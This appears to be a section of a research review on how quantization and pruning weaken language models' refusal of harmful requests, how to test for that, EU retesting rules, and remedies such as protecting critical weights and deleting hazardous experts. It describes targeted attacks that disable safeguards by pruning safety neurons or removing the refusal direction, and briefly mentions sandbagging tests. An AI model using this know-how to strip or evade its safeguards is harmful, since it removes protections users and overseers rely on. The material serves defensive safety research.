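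Removing the suspected weights should then raise the harmful answer's logit more than removing other weights. The controls should be random sets with the same number of weights, drawn from the same layers and similar in magnitude. One random set is not enough, because the effects can vary as widely as they did across Kaya's six random errors. The chance that the suspected weights have a larger effect than every random set by luck is 1 in 7 with six sets and 1 in 20 with 19.

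Each comparison also needs enough prompts. In one model, human raters recorded a rate of 14.3% (2 of 14 responses) for the suspected component and 6.7% (1 of 15) for a random control. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* treats this result as undecided.

Removing random weights may reduce general ability less than removing the suspected ones, so a second control should cause an equal loss of ability. Results from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues include a similar comparison between two compressed versions of Qwen1.5-MoE, one quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ and one with fewer experts. The quantized version lost more accuracy, but its harmful compliance fell by 8.5 points, while the other version's rose by 18.4 points. Lost accuracy alone therefore can't explain the rise.

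Testers should also check the quality of the answers. A model that has stopped refusing may produce vague or wrong text, which is no evidence that a suppressor was holding back a working ability. Graders should give credit for specific, correct content and compare it with what the original model writes when it does answer. Better still, testers can use an ability whose level they already know, as in the experiments on unlearning and password-locked models.

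The tester should also repeat the test with several amounts of damage. If the damage removes a fragile suppressor, competent harmful answers should increase at first and then decrease as damage grows, as in the noise tests for sandbagging. OLMoE fits the first half of this pattern. Its harmful compliance rose by 9.5 points when it used six experts per token instead of the usual eight, and by 36.0 points when it used four. However, a weakened competitor could produce the same curve, so the tester has to use the raw scores to tell the two explanations apart.

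The most direct check on a compressed model is to restore the suspected weights to their original values. If compression broke refusal by damaging those weights, restoring them should bring refusals back and lower the harmful answer's logit, while restoring an equal number of random weights should do neither. Finding no effect is less informative, because a backup may have taken over or compression may have damaged several suppressors at once.

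### Rules on retesting

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on retesting. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs assumed there would be between 5 and 15 of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

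According to the text of the Code on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign it must update their safety report on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for its safety has been seriously undermined, for example by a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the company must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model.

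The examples of such changes are further training, access to new tools and more computation at run time. Compression is not listed, so it triggers an assessment only if it materially changes the model, which a company can't know without testing. The Code provides for this initial testing by requiring lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points, and could include every compressed release. The definition of a model also includes widely used versions, which seems to cover a compressed version that serves most of a company's users.

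Several of the Code's requirements and suggestions match good practice for testing compressed models. Safety reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Code also suggests large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and human labelers who don't know which condition they are judging. But it specifies only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A compressed model could become much more willing to help with fraud or harassment without affecting any of these risks.

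The Code also applies only to the companies that sign it, and volunteers make many of the compressed files that people download. Some of these files come with useful measurements. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites public model cards for the Cloudflare models that list how often a compressed version gives the same answer as the original. For one 4-bit file, the figure is 96.9%. Users would learn much more about refusal from a similar figure for harmful requests, with separate counts of changes from refusal to compliance and from compliance to refusal, than from an accuracy score.

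## How to keep safety behavior through compression

When a test shows that compression has weakened refusal, the simplest remedy is to compress less, since rounding to 8 bits usually disturbs refusal much less than rounding to 4. Low-effort measures for smaller models include adding harmful requests to the calibration data and using AIRD to amplify a pruned model's refusal signal. Other remedies change the compression method. The original developer can also train the model to keep refusing after compression damages it, or remove dangerous knowledge so that safety depends less on refusal.

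### Keeping critical weights at higher precision

Al Hakim and colleagues developed Critical Weight Protection, which rounds only the weights that matter least for safety and fairness. It measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, using the average squared gradient $I$. The safety score is

$$S(w) = I_{\text{harmful}}(w) - \beta\, I_{\text{ordinary}}(w),$$

where the two terms come from harmful requests and ordinary instructions. With the default $\beta$ of 1, a weight scores highly if it matters more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones, much like the set difference that Wei and colleagues used. The researchers add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and let AWQ round the rest to 4 bits. Squaring removes the gradient's sign, but that matters less here than in pruning, because the aim is to preserve both the weights that support refusal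 and those that inhibit it.

The table shows the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests in Korean and Arabic, where plain AWQ had done the most damage.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |
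| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |

These results are better than protection alone can explain. Keeping weights precise should at most make a model behave like the original, but the protected Llama gave over four times as many safe responses in Korean as the original. Rounding the other 40% of weights may have pushed the model towards refusing, or damaged its ability to write harmful answers. The protected models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, but none of the safety benchmarks measures over-refusal, so the models may have become more cautious in general.

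The default setting also loses most of the memory savings from compression. It keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, an average of 11.2 bits per weight, which is more than in an 8-bit model. In the same experiments, ordinary 8-bit rounding with LLM.int8() lowered Llama's share of safe responses by only 1.9 points in Korean and 3.6 in Arabic. Someone who mainly wants to preserve the original behavior could therefore use 8 bits and save more memory.

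Protecting 20% of the weights brings the average down to 6.4 bits. This version of Llama complied with 6.7% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful instructions, compared with 9.0% for plain AWQ and 9.7% for the original. Its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 73.8%. The large gains in Korean and Arabic come from the 60% setting.

### Quantizing with safety in mind

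Most quantization methods are designed to reproduce the original model's outputs on calibration text. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second goal of keeping the quantized model's outputs away from those of the base model that safety training started from. Its method, CAQ, rescales and rotates each layer's weights before rounding and applies the reverse operation to the inputs. Without rounding, these changes would cancel exactly, so they affect only the pattern of rounding errors. Kaya's experiments showed that this pattern can determine whether a model becomes more or less compliant.

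CAQ looks for the changes that minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = D(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quantized}}) - \alpha\, D(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quantized}}),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. Without this restriction, large values of $\alpha$ make the quantized model much worse at predicting text.

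Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 90% while the base model gives it 20%. The loss is −0.59 if the quantized model gives that token 80%, −1.02 if it gives 90%, and −1.41 if it gives 95%. The loss keeps falling even after the quantized model matches the chat model, which could encourage over-refusal. But CAQ can only rearrange rounding errors, which limits how far it can overshoot.

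Wee and colleagues tested CAQ with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, which does more damage than rounding the weights alone. The table compares CAQ with OSTQuant, the method it builds on, by accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions.

| Model | Base | Original chat model | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
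| Qwen2-7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

Quantizing Llama-2-7B with CAQ took only slightly longer on one graphics card (26 minutes instead of 22), and average accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within about a point of OSTQuant's. But these accuracy scores don't show that CAQ preserves refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues found that a model can lose its refusals and keep the same multiple-choice score. CAQ also calibrates on Wikipedia text, where differences between the chat and base models may have little to do with harmful requests.

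*Q-realign* (2026) uses a different second goal. It quantizes each layer to keep the layer's activity close to the original and also to separate the activity for harmful requests from the activity for harmless ones. The two goals conflict because separating the requests moves their activity away from the original values. Greater separation also might not restore refusal, since a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

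### Repairing a model after quantization

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repair the quantized model instead. They use the original model to build a set of preference examples, then train the quantized model on them with DPO. To protect ordinary abilities, they update only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this makes quantized models about as safe as the originals.

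Wee and colleagues object that the repair needs extra data and works only with mixed precision, which gives up some of quantization's efficiency. The repair also depends on finding the weights that refusal needs, and neither of the two importance scores compared by Al Hakim and colleagues does this reliably. When they used the Q-resafe score to choose which 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights to protect, the model complied with 9.3% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, compared with 6.7% under their own score. On Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, the Q-resafe score did better, with 3.4% compliance against 4.8%.

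### Pruning that adapts to the prompt

A model can skip different weights for each prompt. *Probe Pruning* runs a small sample of the prompt's internal activity a few layers ahead to estimate which channels (inputs to a weight matrix) matter for that prompt, then skips the less important ones. This reduces computation, but the full model has to stay in memory because the next prompt may need different channels.

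*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) added a safety check called Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. It compares the sampled activity with records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity looks more like the harmful record, the method reserves some of the places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. With 1,000 channels and 30% pruning, for example, it then keeps 700 channels, 300 chosen for their activity on harmful prompts and 400 by ordinary importance.

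The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests, and the unpruned model's behavior counted as correct. At 30% pruning, the share of prompts the model wrongly accepted fell from 31.3% with ordinary Probe Pruning to 25.4% in Llama-2-7B, and from 16.9% to 9.2% in Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy in separating harmful from harmless prompts also rose, from 62.4% to 74.1% in Llama, so the model wasn't just refusing more of everything. The size of the gain in Llama is uncertain, because the paper's text gives wrong-acceptance rates of 35.3% and 21.6% while its table gives 31.3% and 25.4%.

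The check sensibly relies on the fact that models often still recognize harm when they fail to refuse. Its choice of channels is less reliable, because a channel can be very active on harmful prompts without controlling refusal. If a disguised request doesn't resemble the harmful record, the model applies the same pruning as for any other prompt.

### Training other neurons to take over

If refusal depends on a few components, a developer can train the rest of the network to do without them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, do this with DPO:

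1. They rank neurons by how differently they respond to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. The highest-ranked neurons are the presumed safety neurons.
2. They freeze all of these neurons, so that training can't change them, and switch off the most important ones.
3. They train the remaining network to prefer safe answers.
4. At regular intervals during training, they switch off the next most important group. By the end, all the original safety neurons are off, and any remaining refusals have to come from other parts of the model.
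5. They switch the original neurons back on, so the finished model has both the old safeguard and the new one.

Switching the neurons off gradually keeps the model partly safe and fairly capable throughout training. The training set had only 1,000 safety preferences and 1,000 examples meant to preserve ordinary behavior.

The table shows the results before and after this training. The first three result columns give a score from 0 to 1 for how useful the model's harmful answers are after targeted damage, using two methods that prune safety neurons and one that removes the refusal direction. The researchers searched for the neurons and directions again in each trained model, so the damage was not limited to the original safeguard. The next column gives the undamaged model's average compliance with harmful requests in ten altered forms, such as role-play.

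| Model | Neuron pruning | Second pruning method | Direction removed | Altered requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

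Any extra safety training would have produced some of this improvement. In Gemma, the same DPO training with every neuron left on lowered the score under neuron pruning from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50, and switching off all the safety neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38. The full method, which switches them off gradually, lowered it to 0.23, so the gradual removal accounts for much of the gain. The result is sensitive to the length of training, with a score of 0.45 after one pass through the data and 0.32 after four.

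Pruning three times as many neurons raised the trained models' scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. Ordinary abilities changed little. The largest drop on five benchmarks was 3.7 points, while truthfulness scores rose by 9 to 14 points. The reported figures probably understate over-refusal, because they come from 100 harmless XSTest prompts and the training data included the benchmark's other 150.

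The models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers excluded attackers who retrain the model. They also tested only targeted damage, which is the more important limit for compression.

A backup neuron should still help in some cases. Suppose either of two neurons can sustain refusal alone, and pruning deletes each with a probability of one half. If the deletions are independent, refusal fails only a quarter of the time. But if both neurons barely activate on ordinary calibration text, Wanda could give both a low score and delete them together, so calibrating on some harmful requests would still be worthwhile. To measure how much the backups add, researchers could compress the trained model and one that had the same DPO training with all its neurons on, then compare their refusals.

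### Training refusal to tolerate small errors

Quantization adds a small error to almost every weight, so another approach is to look for weights that still produce refusals after small changes. Let $f(\theta)$ be the safety loss of a model with weights $\theta$. For random noise $v$ scaled by $\rho$, the average damage is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(\theta + \rho v)] - f(\theta).$$

Suppose the loss depends on one weight as $a w^2$, and training has reached the best value, $w = 0$. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weight raises the average loss by $0.01a$, which is 0.5 if $a$ is 50 but only 0.05 if $a$ is 5. The two models have the same loss before the noise is added, so testing them then wouldn't show which is more sensitive to it.

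Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, try to reduce this damage with zeroth-order optimization. Instead of calculating a gradient at the current weights, the method moves the weights a short distance $\beta$ in a random direction $v$, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v.$$

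Each training step then moves the weights in the direction opposite $g$. Because the method measures the loss only at settings near the current weights, it tends to favor weights that still work well after small changes. It learns slowly, so the models first received 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then 10 zeroth-order steps. One version updated only the layers where noise or rounding had hurt safety most.

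This method has faced ordinary 4-bit quantization. The table shows Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Zeroth-order steps, all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Zeroth-order steps, selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

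Most of the benefit came from the ordinary safety training. In the original model, rounding the weights to 4 bits added about 10 points to compliance. After ordinary safety training, it added only about 2, as one would expect if the training had widened the margin by which refusal outscores compliance. The researchers did not measure over-refusal, which more safety training could also increase.

The zeroth-order steps had a smaller effect. The reported rates are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, so the fall from 9.0% to 6.7% is a net change of 7 answers. By McNemar's test, this would be significant only if no more than 9 answers changed label in total. Two other scoring methods also showed improvement for 4-bit weights, which makes the result more credible. The steps added about 13% to training time.

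Qwen2-7B provides less evidence because rounding its weights to 4 bits, before any extra training, lowered its HarmBench compliance from 29.7% to 27.7%. Rounding its activations as well broke the model, and its compliance rate was then 0%, 72% or 100%, depending on the scoring method.

### Training at the precision that ships

A developer can also post-train and evaluate a model at the low precision in which it will be released. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-OSS, the company post-trained the models with their expert weights in MXFP4, a format that takes about 4 bits per weight, and evaluated them at the same precision. The safety results then apply to the weights that people download, unless someone compresses them further.

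In quantization-aware training, the model usually computes with rounded weights while the training program keeps more precise copies. In the earlier example, where rounded values are 0.01 apart, rounding usually erases a change of 0.0005. The precise copy keeps these small changes, so after 20 of them in the same direction it has moved a full step, and the rounded weight changes too. Training can then respond to the effect of that change. If the developer rounds only at the end, no later training can correct the errors.

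But low-precision training can damage refusal if it uses the wrong data. Chen and colleagues tested two methods that train during quantization, using ten harmless examples from a general chat dataset. LLM-QAT trains the whole model, while QLoRA trains a small add-on to a quantized model. The table shows compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Model | Original | LLM-QAT, 8-bit | LLM-QAT, 4-bit | QLoRA, 8-bit | QLoRA, 4-bit |
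|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 15.1% | 16.9% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.2% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 37.1% | 39.4% |

Compliance was almost as high at 8 bits as at 4, so most of the damage probably came from the training rather than the rounding. The 4-bit LLM-QAT version of Llama-2 scored slightly better than the original on one test of ordinary chat, 6.71 against 6.65 out of 10, so a check of quality alone would have missed the loss of safety. Developers who train at low precision should include refusals in the data. They also need to vet that data, because replacing the harmless examples with ten harmful ones raised Llama-2's compliance above 70% with either method.

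### Removing what refusal has to hold back

Refusal matters less if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. B-TAP removes weights responsible for harmful answers, and distilling an unlearned model into a randomly initialized one avoids transferring hidden knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, which moves a mixture-of-experts model's hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can delete before release.

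REX adds eight new experts to each layer. It copies them from the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text trains the old ones with the new ones switched off. The router learns to send the two kinds of text to different experts. REX then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to unlearn some of the hazardous knowledge that remains.

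The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. The fine-tuning in the fourth results column used general instructions and took place after the experts were removed. The last column shows how much general knowledge the original model lost when RMU was applied.

| Model and subject | Original | Experts deleted | Plus RMU | Then fine-tuned | General knowledge lost |
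|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 5.2 points |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 4.0 points |
| Gemma-4-26B, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 1.7 points |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 0.9 points |
| Gemma-4-26B, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 35.7% | 2.4 points |

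Deleting the experts removed only part of the knowledge. On the biology test, RMU accounted for 30 of the 51 points Qwen lost, and fine-tuning brought accuracy back to almost exactly its level before RMU. This suggests RMU mostly suppressed the knowledge that remained. The deletion seems to have survived fine-tuning better. When Jin and colleagues applied RMU to the original Qwen without moving or deleting any experts, the same fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 78.8%.

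The researchers report a smaller rebound, to 42.8%, when they fine-tuned Qwen with the new experts attached and deleted them afterwards. New hazardous knowledge went mainly into those experts, which the public would never receive. But only the developer can do this, because someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts. The 63.0% figure is a better guide to the rebound when that person fine-tunes the model.

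Compression can't restore an expert that is missing from the file, but it could in principle reverse some of RMU's suppression. The main experiments test fine-tuning rather than compression. Fan and colleagues' earlier result is reassuring because their RMU model's score on the same kind of questions did not rise after 4-bit rounding.

Biology and health accounted for 57% to 75% of the general knowledge lost after the biology removal. Other losses were less predictable, such as when removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma lowered its accuracy on school math problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. Removal also covers only the subjects a developer chooses, so the model still needs refusal for other harms, such as harassment and fraud.

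### Choosing between the remedies

The table compares the remedies and shows which ones have been tested under ordinary compression, which is done to save memory or computation rather than to break safeguards.

| Remedy | Ordinary compression tested | Main result | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Weight Protection | 4-bit AWQ | Safe responses in Arabic rose from 24.7% to 89.1% in Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 bits per weight by default |
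| CAQ | 4-bit weights and activations | Safety scores rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points | Scores don't measure refusal |
| Q-resafe | Quantization | Safety returned to about the original level | Extra data and training |
| Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning | 30% pruning during use | Wrong acceptances fell from 31.3% to 25.4% in Llama-2-7B | Full model stays in memory |
| Addition by Subtraction | None | Score under neuron pruning fell from 0.81 to 0.11 in Llama-3-8B | Effect on compression unknown |
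| Zeroth-order training | 4-bit weights, with and without 4-bit activations | Compliance fell from 9.0% to 6.7% in 4-bit Llama-3-8B | Small gain, 13% more training time |
| Training at shipped precision | 4-bit and 8-bit training | Safety tests cover the released weights | Harmless data can weaken refusal |
| Removable experts | None | Hazardous biology score fell from 83.2% to 32.4% in Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2 points of general knowledge |

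The results come from different models, benchmarks and judges, so readers can't use the table to rank the remedies. The choice also depends on who is compressing the model. A volunteer who wants to shrink someone else's model can try 8 bits first and, if the result is still too large, use calibration text that includes harmful requests or protect a small share of the weights. A developer that expects others to compress its model can do more before release. The results for Llama-3-8B suggest starting with ordinary safety training, because 100 steps of it removed most of the extra compliance that 4-bit rounding had caused. The developer could then publish its own compressed versions with their refusal test results, so fewer people have to rely on untested files.
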